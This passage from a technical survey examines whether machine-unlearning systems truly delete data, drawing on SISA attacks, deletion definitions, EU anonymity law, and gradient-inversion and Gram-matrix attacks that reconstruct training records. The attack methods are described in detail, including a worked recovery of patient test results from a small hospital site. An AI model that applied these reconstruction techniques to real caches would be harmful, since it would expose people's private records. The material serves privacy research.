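SISA splits the records at random into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the model for its shard. Suppose that a system has 1,000 records in ten shards, and that the published predictions reveal which 100 people are in the first shard. If all of them ask for deletion, the first shard is empty. Retraining from scratch would almost never produce this state, because the chance that a random assignment of the other 900 records leaves the first shard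 empty is about $10^{-41}$.

Gupta and colleagues demonstrated a practical attack on SISA with three image datasets. To prevent such attacks, they propose publishing only outputs that are differentially private with respect to the stored random choices, so that changing one choice barely changes what the public sees. Deletion requests can then depend only slightly on those choices, so a guarantee proved for requests independent of the choices extends to dependent requests with somewhat weaker parameters. In their experiments, less noise than the theorem requires stopped the attacks.

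The remedy works for any kind of model, including deep networks, but it hides the internal state without deleting anything from it. It also protects the random choices rather than the training records, so someone who copies the stored shards and their models gets them with no noise added.

### How small leaks add up

Limiting what one published model reveals may not be enough, because a system that handles deletions publishes many models. Chourasia and Shah (2023) prove in *Forget Unlearning* that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some system satisfies the usual guarantee at every release and still lets an observer identify a deleted record from the releases that follow its deletion.

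The system in their proof publishes a count. Each record holds a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a person has a certain illness, and each request replaces one record with another. After request $j$, the secret state contains the current number of yes answers, $c_j$, and the number of yes answers among all the records deleted so far, $b_j$. The system publishes

$$c_j + \frac{b_j}{j} + \text{noise}$$

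with noise from a Laplace distribution of scale $1/\varepsilon$. Since $b_j$ cannot exceed $j$, the extra term lies between 0 and 1. Noise of this scale masks a shift of up to one unit, so each release satisfies the guarantee.

But a deleted yes stays in $b_j$ permanently and shifts release $j$ by $1/j$. Each release can therefore make one answer look up to $e^{\varepsilon/j}$ times as likely as the other. If the deletion happened at request $i$, the exponents add up to

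$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{i+1} + \frac{1}{i+2} + \dots\right)$$

which grows without limit.

This calculation proves less than the theorem states. The total reaches its maximum only if the noise pushes every release in the same direction, which becomes less likely with each release. An observer's typical success depends on the sum of the squared shifts, which is finite. For example, if $\varepsilon = 1$ and the deletion comes at the first request, an observer who knows every other record can tell yes from no about 70 per cent of the time from one release, and at most 79 per cent from infinitely many.

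A small change to the system does give the full result. Suppose it adds one deleted person's answer to every release without dividing it by $j$. Each release still satisfies the guarantee, but the noise averages out. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the average of 100 releases identifies the answer more than 99 per cent of the time. If the system cycled through the deleted people, it would eventually expose all of them.

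The theorem therefore correctly shows that the guarantee permits leaks in some systems that keep a secret state. However, both versions of the system leak by design, and a real operator would have no good reason to add deleted answers to a published count. A cached Hessian affects later models only indirectly, and the theorem does not show that those models reveal anything about a deleted record.

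### Deletion without a secret state

Chourasia and Shah respond by requiring deletion to be stateless, meaning that the algorithm may use the current dataset, the request and the last published model, but no secret statistics computed from the data. Every later model then comes from the first model after the deletion and from data that no longer include the record. Together, these models cannot contain more information about the record than the first one does, so it is enough to limit the information about the record in that first model.

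Chourasia and Shah also stop using retraining as the standard, because even perfect retraining can leak information about deleted records when deletion requests depend on earlier results. For example, a system might publish the sum of its records, with a publicly known pattern that people with negative values leave if the sum is negative and people with positive values leave otherwise. Say two of the records are −2 and 2, and the third is either −1 or 1. If the third is −1, the sum is −1, the two negative records are deleted and the new sum is 2. If the third is 1, the sum is 1, the two positive records are deleted and the new sum is −2. The new sum alone therefore reveals whether the deleted third record was −1 or 1. To prevent this, Chourasia and Shah require the new model to be close to some random output that does not depend on the deleted record.

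Their own method is noisy gradient descent, which adds Gaussian noise at every step. Training satisfies a form of differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon_{dp}$, which protects the people who stay. To delete a record, the operator erases it and runs $K$ more noisy steps on the remaining data, starting from the current model. Each step shrinks the difference that the deleted record made, and the noise covers what is left. For convex losses with regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), the deleted record has the stronger protection $\varepsilon_{dd}$ if

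$$K \ge 4\kappa \ln\frac{\varepsilon_{dp}}{\varepsilon_{dd}}$$

where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. For $\kappa = 10$, $\varepsilon_{dp} = 1$ and $\varepsilon_{dd} = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $40 \times \ln 10 \approx 92.1$, so the operator needs 93 steps. The number does not depend on how many records the operator deletes at once.

Keeping the model accurate requires more steps. When the forget set is small, the theorem's condition for accuracy is $K \ge 4\kappa \ln(5\kappa)$, which gives 157 steps in this example. By the same theorem, training a model of 7,850 parameters from scratch on 60,000 records takes 439 steps if the Rényi divergence, the theorem's measure of closeness, has order 2. Deletion therefore takes a little over a third as many steps as retraining.

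The protection in this example is weak. At $\varepsilon_{dd} = 0.1$, the paper's bound still allows an attacker to choose correctly between two equally likely candidates for the deleted record 72 per cent of the time. The bound also assumes that deletion requests do not depend on published models. If the people making requests have seen $p$ models, the parameter rises to $\varepsilon_{dd} + p\,\varepsilon_{dp}$. In this example, a single model raises it to 1.1, and the bound no longer limits the attacker's accuracy. Protection when requests depend on published models needs a much smaller $\varepsilon_{dp}$, and therefore more noise.

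Deletion is harder to guarantee for deep networks. Chourasia and Shah's theorem for non-convex losses requires a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of parameters. The number of steps grows accordingly, which makes the guarantee impractical for networks with millions of parameters.

Noisy gradient descent also reads all the remaining records at every step, so the operator can do without the cache but must keep the raw data, which supporters of aggregates want to avoid. In general, an operator can do without both only if the model itself stores more. Radić and colleagues calculate how much more for a classifier that separates positive from negative examples at a single threshold. If there are 1,024 times as many possible records as actual ones, ordinary training keeps about 10 bits of information about the dataset. A model that can handle any 100 deletions without a cache or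 the remaining records has to keep on the order of 1,000 bits.

### Definitions that include the operator's memory

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) proposes a cryptographic definition of deletion that compares the real world with an imaginary one in which the person never sent any data. After a deletion, the operator's memory and its communications with everyone except that person must together be nearly indistinguishable between the two worlds. A cache of gradient or Jacobian statistics is part of that memory, so the definition covers it.

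Garg and colleagues say that their definition goes further than the GDPR, which they read as requiring an operator to delete data but not what it derived from the data. The definition is a guide for honest operators and can't be used to detect a dishonest one, who could always make a secret copy.

*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues that the definition forbids too much. A public bulletin board could never satisfy it, because other people read a post before its author deletes it. The paper proposes deletion-as-control, under which an operator may use a person's data freely until that person asks for deletion. Afterwards, the operator's internal state must have a plausible explanation that does not involve that person. If the person had sent nothing and everyone else had sent the same messages, the operator must have been able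 to reach the same state through different random choices that were about as likely as the real ones.

A system can meet this standard without changing its state in response to a deletion request. In one of their examples, the state starts as a random string of bits, and each incoming message flips the bits at the positions where the message has a 1. The system ignores deletion requests but still satisfies the definition perfectly, because a different random starting string would produce the same final state without the person's message. For a similar reason, an operator who trains with differential privacy and then erases the dataset can ignore later requests. A cache with enough noise from the start could also stay unchanged, with some loss of accuracy.

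Exact caches differ in how well they meet the standard. Feature moments over fixed features meet it well, because subtracting a record's terms leaves the same matrices as computing them from the remaining records alone. Cohen and colleagues call this property history independence and prove that a general form of it implies deletion-as-control.

Subtracting a deleted record's contribution from a stored Hessian does not remove all of the record's influence, because the remaining second derivatives were computed at parameters that the record influenced. RELOAD's summed gradient contains the deleted record's gradient until the operator performs the unlearning.

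A complete ban on secret statistics would therefore forbid some caches that retain nothing about the people whose records were deleted. Chourasia and Shah give a looser version of their requirement, which forbids only secret states that deleted records may have influenced. An exactly updated moment matrix satisfies this version.

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) propose a more recent definition, *system-aware unlearning*, in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*. It covers the model, any stored records and any auxiliary statistics, since an attacker who breaks in could take all of them. In return, it relaxes the comparison, requiring only that the stored state look as if the operator had trained on some fixed subset of the original data, without the deleted records. Lu and colleagues argue that this is enough because an attacker can't steal records that the operator never kept.

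This approach suits models that depend on few records. For example, the boundary of a support vector machine classifier depends only on the records closest to it, so an operator who stores only those records can delete anyone else without doing anything. The relaxation helps little with a Hessian or a Gram matrix, because every record contributes to the sum. In a breach, storing a few people's raw records would expose those records fully, while storing aggregates would expose everyone to a lesser and uncertain degree.

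Other ways of relaxing the definition can make it meaningless. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) allows an operator to retain information about a deleted person if it is already present in what third parties have seen. Cohen and colleagues point out that an operator could satisfy this rule by publishing its internal state. An operator that published its cache would then no longer have a duty to delete from it.

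### When EU law treats an aggregate as anonymous

None of these definitions is law. The GDPR's right to erasure, in Article 17, covers only personal data, so it can apply to a cache only if the cache is personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if the operator or anyone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. Information that does not meet this test is anonymous, and the regulation does not apply to it.

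The legal test therefore depends on what someone could realistically find out from the cache, whereas the mathematical tests depend on whether the cache resembles one computed without that person's data. The legal answer can change when attacks improve, even if the cache stays the same. A correction vector stored under a person's identity fairly clearly relates to an identified person, but the legal status of a sum over thousands of records is much less certain.

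The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed the related question of whether trained models are anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtains it through queries, deliberately or not. Authorities decide case by case and may consider evidence including tests of membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction.

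The opinion is about models, but it applies the test in Recital 26, which covers information of any kind, so a cache would probably have to meet the same standard. An operator who claims a cache is anonymous would then need evidence from attacks on the cache itself, which RELOAD and ADE still lack.

Whether stored statistics are personal data may also depend on who holds them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on coded comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency, had sent to a consultancy while keeping the key. The court held that such data can be personal for the body with the key and anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. By the same reasoning, a summed gradient might be anonymous for an outside contractor but personal data for the operator, who can subtract the retained records' contributions from it.

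In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators not to adopt the change. The proposed wording would do little to help an operator who still holds the retain set, because it takes into account the means of identification each holder has.

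## Whether a stored gradient can be turned back into records

Nearly all the evidence about what an attacker could extract from a stored gradient comes from federated learning, where researchers have tried to reconstruct records from gradients computed on one to about a thousand records. A gradient kept for unlearning may cover tens of thousands, so how far this evidence applies depends on how well the attacks work as the number of records grows.

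### One record

A fully connected layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias vector $b$, producing $z = Wx + b$. Each row of $W$, together with its entry of $b$, is a neuron. Let $\delta$ be the error signal, which is the derivative of the record's loss with respect to $z$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \delta\, x^{T}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta$$

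Row $j$ of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by $\delta_j$, and entry $j$ of the bias gradient is $\delta_j$. If $\delta_j$ is nonzero, dividing the row by that entry returns the input exactly. In the network's first layer, that input is the record itself.

Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, so the division returns only the features that those layers computed. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, work backwards from the features to the picture, one layer at a time. Earlier methods of this kind required invertible activation functions, so they could not handle ReLU, a very common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Eltaras and colleagues need only the derivative of ReLU, which is 1 where ReLU's output is positive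 and 0 elsewhere.

A cache that stored each record's plain gradient would therefore be little safer than one that stored the records themselves. The correction vectors of Qiao and colleagues are similar, but each vector sums a record's gradients from many training steps and transforms them using the curvature of the loss, so the simple division does not apply.

### Two records

Suppose that a gradient covers two records with inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and that one neuron's error signals for them are 0.3 and −0.1. The neuron's row of the weight gradient is then

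$$0.3\,(1, 0) - 0.1\,(0, 1) = (0.3, -0.1)$$

and its bias gradient is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. The division gives $(1.5, -0.5)$, which is neither record. It is 1.5 times the first record minus 0.5 times the second. Mathematicians call this an affine mixture, meaning that the weights add up to 1, although some of them may be negative.

Another neuron weights the same records differently. If its error signals are 0.1 and 0.3, the division gives $(0.25, 0.75)$. The two neurons' results lie on a straight line that also passes through both records, so an attacker learns the line. The attacker can't tell where on it the records are, because any two different points on the line would produce the same results with suitable error signals.

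Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, prove that when a gradient is summed over $B$ records, every neuron's ratio is an affine mixture of the $B$ inputs. All the ratios therefore lie in a flat space that contains the inputs and has at most $B - 1$ dimensions, such as a line for two records or a plane for three.

### Separating the mixture

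With ReLU, a gradient computed over many records can sometimes still reveal one of them. A record that gives a neuron a pre-activation of zero or less adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If exactly one record activates the neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that record.

In ordinary training, a gradient isolates a single record's contribution only by luck, but a malicious server in federated learning can arrange this by changing the model before sending it out. *ARES* (2026) describes several such attacks, including one that makes each record affect a different neuron's gradient. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which the server can check the result. The server gives several neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each neuron responds to the records on one side of a boundary and the boundaries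 are parallel. Comparing two neurons isolates the records between their boundaries. If an algebraic test shows that there is exactly one, the server computes its features and target value. If there are more, the server moves the boundaries and asks for another gradient.

Diana and colleagues report exact recovery of records from large batches of tabular data, such as census incomes. An earlier attack of the same family recovered up to 1,024 photographs per batch in ten rounds. These results do not carry over directly to a stolen cache, because the thief has only one gradient, computed at parameters chosen for accuracy, and can't request another. An insider might be able to plant weights designed for the attack before the operator computes the gradient, but that insider could simply copy the records.

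A passive attacker has to separate the mixture without changing the model. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) does this with independent component analysis. Each row of the weight gradient is a different mixture of the inputs, much as each microphone in a noisy room records a different mixture of voices. A mixture of many independent signals looks more like a bell curve than each signal does, so the attacker searches for combinations of rows whose values look as little like a bell curve as possible. The attack worked on photographs of the size used in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and on batches of up to 1,024. For networks with convolutional layers, it first recovers the features and then searches for a picture that would produce them.

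Bouros and Liavas instead estimate the flat space from the ratios, then search it for a batch of inputs that reproduces the gradient. For 64 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, this can reduce the search from 786,432 pixel values to 4,032 coefficients.

### Searching for data that fit the gradient

An attacker can also recover records by guessing instead of using algebra, an approach Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019. The attacker starts with random noise in place of the records, computes the gradient that the noise would produce, and adjusts the noise to bring that gradient closer to the real one. After thousands of adjustments, the noise may turn into the training data. Eltaras and colleagues report that the original version recovered batches of up to eight small images from simple networks.

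Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, made two changes that most later attacks have kept. They compare the directions of the two gradients and ignore their lengths, and they penalise images whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because real photographs are mostly smooth. In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{x',\,y'}\; 1 - \cos\big(g(x', y'),\, g\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

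where $g$ is the real gradient, $g(x', y')$ is the gradient of the guessed inputs and labels, and $\mathrm{TV}$ measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. Geiping and colleagues showed that the attack works on trained deep networks as well as untrained ones, which matters for a cache computed at the end of training. Their method reached batches of about 100 small images, and *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) still gave 100 as the limit a year later.

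Batch normalisation makes these attacks harder because each record's gradient then depends on the rest of its batch. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found that published attacks were impractical when the devices kept updating their normalisation statistics, but they built an attack that worked in that setting. Batch normalisation therefore gives a ResNet-18 cache some protection at most.

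### What recent attacks recover

Bouros and Liavas compared their method with the two older ones on networks of three fully connected layers, the first two with 512 neurons each. These networks used LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The attackers knew the batch size but not the labels. The table gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a person, averaged over five batches. Identical images score 0, so lower scores mean better reconstructions. The first three columns of scores are for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs, and the last is for CIFAR-10, which has smaller images.

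| Records in the sum | Geiping and colleagues | Cocktail Party attack | Bouros and Liavas | Bouros and Liavas, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.115 | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.087 |
| 32 | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.062 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 0.329 | 0.229 | 0.067 | 0.139 |
| 128 | 0.406 | 0.274 | 0.092 | 0.481 |
| 256 | 0.556 | 0.394 | 0.331 | 0.581 |

Every method gets worse as the gradient is summed over more photographs, but the newest method still does better at 128 photographs than the 2020 method did at 16. Results also depend on the network. With plain ReLU on Tiny-ImageNet, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, which left too few ratios to estimate the flat space. The newest method then scored 0.563 at 64 photographs, far worse than the Cocktail Party attack's 0.230 (lower is better).

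Larger networks are also vulnerable. In Bouros and Liavas's tests on VGG-16, a large image network, the Cocktail Party attack recovered features from batches of 256 with an average cosine similarity of 0.919 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks vision transformers fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains only small matrices added to the model. At a batch size of four, it improved the LPIPS score of an earlier attack from 0.153 to 0.042. The improvement was smaller at 16 and 32 because averaging over the batch obscured most of the positional information the attack uses.

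Text has a weakness that images lack, because a language model's vocabulary is finite and an attacker can test candidate words one by one. *MineGrad* (2026), another attack on LoRA fine-tuning, recovered at least 97.8 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) from batches of eight sequences on five text collections, and between 41.6 and 52.2 per cent from batches of 64. *SOMP* (2026) tested GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on film reviews and shorter texts. Reconstruction again got worse with larger batches, and batch size made more difference than text length.

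These scores come from comparing each reconstruction with the original, which a real attacker doesn't have. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that reconstruction is therefore less threatening than it looks, because an attacker has no objective way to tell whether a reconstructed record, however convincing, was in the training data. This objection is strongest for tabular data, where a wrong row of plausible numbers looks just like a right one. It is weaker for photographs and text, since the search is unlikely to produce a legible letter with a name and address by chance. A malicious server can check its reconstructions with the test devised by Diana and colleagues, but someone who steals a cache cannot use that test.

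### From a batch to a whole training set

The size of the layer limits the algebraic attacks. A layer with 512 neurons supplies 512 mixtures, so independent component analysis can separate at most 512 records. The flat space containing the records also stops being informative when a sum covers too many of them. CIFAR images have 3,072 pixel values each, so once a sum covers more than 3,072 different images, the space normally fills all 3,072 dimensions, and knowing that the images lie in it rules out nothing. Tabular data reach this point much sooner, because a table with ten columns has only ten dimensions.

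In the ResNet-18 networks that Newatia and colleagues used to test RELOAD, only the last layer is fully connected. For CIFAR-100, that layer has 100 neurons, one per class, and every training image contributes to each neuron's gradient. Dividing each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient therefore gives an attacker 100 mixtures of 50,000 feature vectors, and no known method can separate them.

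The search is the only method left, and computing time would not prevent it on a network this small. Bouros and Liavas ran their attacks for 25,000 adjustments. In an attack on the whole training set, each adjustment would take at least as much computation as one pass over the data. Newatia and colleagues trained their networks for 182 passes, so the attack would take at least 137 times as much computation as training did. That is practical for a model that trains on a single inexpensive processor, but it is much less certain that the search would find anything.

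Comparing the number of equations a gradient provides with the number of unknown pixel values gives a first indication of whether the images can be recovered. For the whole CIFAR-100 training set, a ResNet-18 gradient provides one equation for about every fourteen unknowns. The two numbers would be equal at about 3,600 images.

When a large model is fine-tuned on a few documents, however, the gradient has more entries than there are unknown tokens. If a language model with 7 billion parameters is fine-tuned on 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each, its full gradient has 14,000 entries for every unknown token. Even if the operator uses LoRA and trains only 4.2 million parameters, the gradient still has about eight entries per token. This example is hypothetical because the language-model version of RELOAD stores no gradient, but other operators might keep one.

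These counts do not show whether anyone can recover the records, because an attacker can have enough equations and still fail. The three-layer network that Bouros and Liavas attacked on CIFAR-10 has about 1.84 million parameters, and a batch of 256 images has 786,432 pixel values. That gave the attacker more than two equations per unknown, but the reconstructions still looked little like the originals. The equations may repeat one another, and even when only one batch fits them, the search can get stuck on a wrong answer. Similarly, if the language model's layers are 4,096 numbers wide, 500,000 tokens will normally fill all the dimensions, so the flat space does not help the attacker, even with 14,000 gradient entries per token.

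Having fewer equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee safety either, because the attacker knows things that the count leaves out. In *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) say that a gradient is often not enough to reconstruct the data without prior knowledge. They supply that knowledge with a generative model, a network trained to turn short lists of numbers into realistic images, so the attacker can search over these lists instead of the pixels. If 200 numbers were enough to describe a CIFAR image, the whole training set would have 10 million unknowns, fewer than the gradient's 11.2 million entries. But the model's images look realistic even when they are wrong.

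The count also treats all records alike, but a record that the model predicts almost perfectly has an error signal close to zero and so contributes little to the gradient. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in Newatia and colleagues' experiments classified 99.76 per cent of its training images correctly, which leaves about 120 misclassified. Each of those has an error signal of at least 0.5 in size for the correct class, so together they contribute at least 60. If the other 49,880 images have errors of 0.0001 each, they add only about 5, and the cached sum behaves more like a batch of 120 than one of 50,000. If their errors are 0.01 each, they add about 500 and hide the 120 quite well. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to a real cache. The answer matters most for people whose records are unusual and therefore hard to predict.

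### RELOAD's reasons for calling its cache safe

Newatia and colleagues' first reason is that an attacker doesn't know the batch size, but the size is seldom secret when the batch is a whole training set. Keeping it secret would also give little protection, because Bouros and Liavas show that the attacker may not need it. When a batch is smaller than the layer, the attacker can usually work out its size from the rank of the weight gradient, which is the number of independent rows. Guessing too high often helps. On CIFAR-10 with ReLU and 16 images, one version of their attack scored 0.161 (lower is better) when it assumed the right number, 0.236 when it assumed 12, and 0.034 when it assumed 32. The higher guess helped because the spare slots absorbed duplicates. Bouros and Liavas kept the 16 best reconstructions, so an attacker would have to be able to recognise the good ones.

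Many attacks do not need every record to have a different label, so the objection about labels is only partly right. Bouros and Liavas reconstructed batches of 64 images from ten classes with a score of 0.139 without knowing the labels, and in any such batch at least seven images must share a label. Knowing the labels does help the attacker. On VGG-16, it raised the match between recovered and real features from 0.614 to 0.957 for one version of the attack at a batch size of 256. In a benchmark like CIFAR-100, where all the classes are the same size, the attacker knows how often each label occurs without seeing any data.

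Newatia and colleagues' remaining reason is that reconstructed images are mostly unrecognisable, and they cite Geiping and colleagues as support. That was a fair description of large batches in 2020, but Geiping and colleagues concluded that averaging over several images "does not protect the user's privacy". Reconstructions have also improved a great deal since then, as the results on Tiny-ImageNet show. Poor image quality is also not reassuring for people whose records are text, because recovering half the words can be enough to understand a letter.

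All three reasons are therefore weak as stated, but the cache has two better defences. The gradient is summed over far more records than in any published attack, and training ends near a minimum. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) treats attacks as nearly impossible at parameters where every record's gradient is very small. A gradient cached after training may not meet this condition, because large gradients can cancel to give a small total. RELOAD itself relies on such cancellation when the total is almost zero. A small total still helps against a thief who has only the cache and the model, since at an exact minimum the sum is zero and adds nothing to what the model already reveals.

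Neither defence works against an insider who holds the retain set and subtracts its gradient, because the result covers only the forget set. If the forget set is a single record, dividing a row of the last layer's weight gradient by the matching bias gradient returns the record's 512 features almost exactly, with batch normalisation as the main source of error. The attacker must still reconstruct the image from those features. If the forget set has 100 images, attackers have already recovered images from gradients summed over about that many, though mostly in networks with wider fully connected layers than a ResNet-18 has.

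### No direct attack so far

As of December 2026, no published attack appears to target a gradient summed over a whole training set and kept for unlearning. The two closest papers study federated unlearning, where devices ask a server to remove their data from a shared model, and neither starts from a single stored sum. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) reconstructs forgotten records from differences between gradients, and *DRAUN* (2025) also reconstructs data in this setting.

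The lack of attacks is weak evidence of safety, because RELOAD has existed only since 2024 and few other methods keep such a gradient. Newatia and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could compute the same cache for CIFAR-100 and try to reverse it. An informative test would start with a training set of a few hundred images, where existing attacks might succeed, and enlarge it until they fail.

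## Whether second-order and Jacobian statistics can be turned back into records

Curvature matrices and feature moments are built from products of features, so an attacker has to solve different equations than for a summed gradient. The simplest is the Gram matrix $X^TX$. The evidence that records can be recovered is stronger for it than for stored gradients, because researchers have recovered real people's records from it and from closely related statistics.

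### Rotated data with the same Gram matrix

Suppose that two records have the features (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their Gram matrix has 9 and 16 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The records (2.12, 2.83) and (−2.12, 2.83) give the same matrix, apart from rounding. This works for any dataset. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $Q^TQ = I$, then

$$(QX)^T(QX) = X^TQ^TQX = X^TX$$

Multiplying by $Q$ rotates the rows of $X$, replacing each record with a mixture of all the records. Someone with only $X^TX$ cannot tell the real data from any of the infinitely many rotated versions.

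Keret and Shojaie (2025), in *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression*, calculate how much freedom the Gram matrix leaves in the underlying records. A table of $n$ records with $p$ features contains $np$ numbers, and the Gram matrix places $p(p+1)/2$ constraints on them. For 1,000 records with 10 features, that is 55 constraints on 10,000 numbers, which leaves 9,945 degrees of freedom. They conclude that an organisation can reasonably release the matrix when the table has many more records than features, although they acknowledge that the matrix gives no differential privacy.

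The freedom left in the records shrinks quickly when there are fewer records than features. Rotations of $n$ rows have only $n(n-1)/2$ dimensions. For 100 records with 512 features each, that is 4,950 dimensions, so the matrix determines 46,250 of the records' 51,200 degrees of freedom. For a single record, it determines everything except the sign.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) base the privacy guarantee in *FedHiP* on the rotation argument. In their federated learning scheme, each device computes features with a frozen network and sends the server a Gram matrix and a linear classifier. They argue that the server cannot recover the features or labels because infinitely many rotated versions of them would produce the same Gram matrix and classifier.

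*On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, by Wynne (2025), reaches a similar conclusion for simple models in a different way. A Bayesian posterior is a probability distribution over a model's parameters, given the training data. If the model estimates only the mean of normally distributed data, an attacker who matches the posterior perfectly learns only the number of records and their sum. For linear regression, the attacker learns $X^TX$ and $X^Ty$, the same moments an operator would cache.

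Wynne's result also shows that the attacker learns more as the model uses more features. If each record is a number $x$ and the model uses the features $1$, $x$ and $x^2$, the Gram matrix contains the count and the sums of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$. The records 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have the same count, sum and sum of squares as 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9, but the cubes add up to 1,800 for the first set and 1,710 for the second. No other five whole numbers match all five values stored for the first set. The rotation argument fails here because the third feature must be the square of the second, and a rotation almost never preserves that relationship.

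### A hospital with three patients

Rotating a table of zeros and ones usually gives fractions and negative numbers, so an attacker who knows that the data are binary can rule out nearly every rotation. Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo (2026), in *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, demonstrate this with COVID-19 test data from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The cardiology site had three patients. The table recorded whether each patient tested positive, was male and used drive-through testing. Its Gram matrix was

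$$X^TX = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With binary data, each diagonal entry counts the patients with one attribute, and each off-diagonal entry counts the patients with both of two attributes. One patient therefore tested positive, one was male and none used the drive-through. The zero in the first row and second column means that no male patient tested positive. The three records must be a female patient who tested positive, a male patient who tested negative and a female patient who tested negative. The matrix does not give names, but anyone who knows which male patient attended the site learns his test result.

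For larger tables, Hanada and colleagues use 0–1 integer programming, a standard method for finding zeros and ones that satisfy a set of equations. They list every possible row pattern $u_r$ and let $a_{ir}$ equal 1 if patient $i$ has pattern $r$. The solver then looks for values with

$$\sum_r a_{ir} = 1, \qquad \sum_{i,r} a_{ir}\,u_{rj}\,u_{rk} = (X^TX)_{jk}$$

The first equation gives each patient exactly one pattern, and the second makes the table match the Gram matrix. The tests used random binary tables with 2 to 20 patients and 3, 5 or 10 columns. Without added noise, the solver often recovered the whole table, especially when there were few patients. Small groups are common in such data. A quarter of the sites in the hospital dataset had four patients or fewer.

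With three binary columns and a known number of patients, the solution is always unique for up to three patients. The smallest ambiguous case has four patients. The patterns 111, 100, 010 and 001 give the same matrix as 110, 101, 011 and 000, because in both tables each attribute occurs in two patients and each pair of attributes occurs together in one.

Even a large group may leave few possible tables. For 1,000 patients and three binary columns, at most 251 tables fit any given Gram matrix. Those tables may still reveal little about anyone if hundreds of patients share each pattern. With ten columns there are 1,024 possible patterns, but the matrix and the number of patients supply only 56 numbers. Keret and Shojaie therefore reasonably argue that recovering an individual record is generally infeasible when there are many more records than columns, even with binary data. However, their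 argument is about typical records, and the exceptions can be serious.

### People with rare features

Suppose that a table covers a million people and that one column marks a disease that only one of them has. The row of the Gram matrix for that column is

$$(X^TX)_{jk} = \sum_i x_{ij}\,x_{ik} = x_{i^*k}$$

where $j$ is the disease column and $i^*$ is the person with the disease. Everyone else contributes zero, so the row is that person's complete record, including exact values such as age and income. The other 999,999 records provide no protection. If two people have the disease, the row is the sum of their records, and either of them could subtract their own to get the other's.

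The same leak affects the target moments $X^TY$ in classification. Each column of $Y$ marks the records in one class, so each column of $X^TY$ is the sum of that class's feature vectors. In Tang and colleagues' scheme, the server can compute $X^TY$ by multiplying the two matrices that a device sends. If the device has only one photograph of a cat, the cat column is that photograph's feature vector. Rotations cannot hide this vector, because they must leave the labels as zeros and ones and so cannot change the number of cats.

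Before discarding the raw data, an operator can check for this leak by counting how many records have a nonzero value for each feature and how many belong to each class. Merging rare categories would remove the most obvious cases but reduce accuracy somewhat.

### What else the attacker may know

An attacker can subtract the contributions of any records they already know, as with a summed gradient. If only one unknown record remains, the attacker recovers it up to its sign.

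Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, can also help an attacker. Keret and Shojaie propose releasing such data with the Gram matrix to make statistical estimates more accurate. They note that the synthetic records may reveal that a feature lies within a certain range or takes only certain values, which rules out many rotations. Choosing the rotation closest to the synthetic data would not necessarily help, though. If there are $m$ synthetic records, an attacker can include all of them in a reconstruction and still have $(n-m)p - p(p+1)/2$ numbers free. The reconstruction is then only as close to the real records as the synthetic ones were. Keret and Shojaie suggest releasing fewer synthetic records to lower the privacy risk. In one simulation with 20,000 real records, their method was more precise with 500 synthetic records than the ordinary method was with 20,000.

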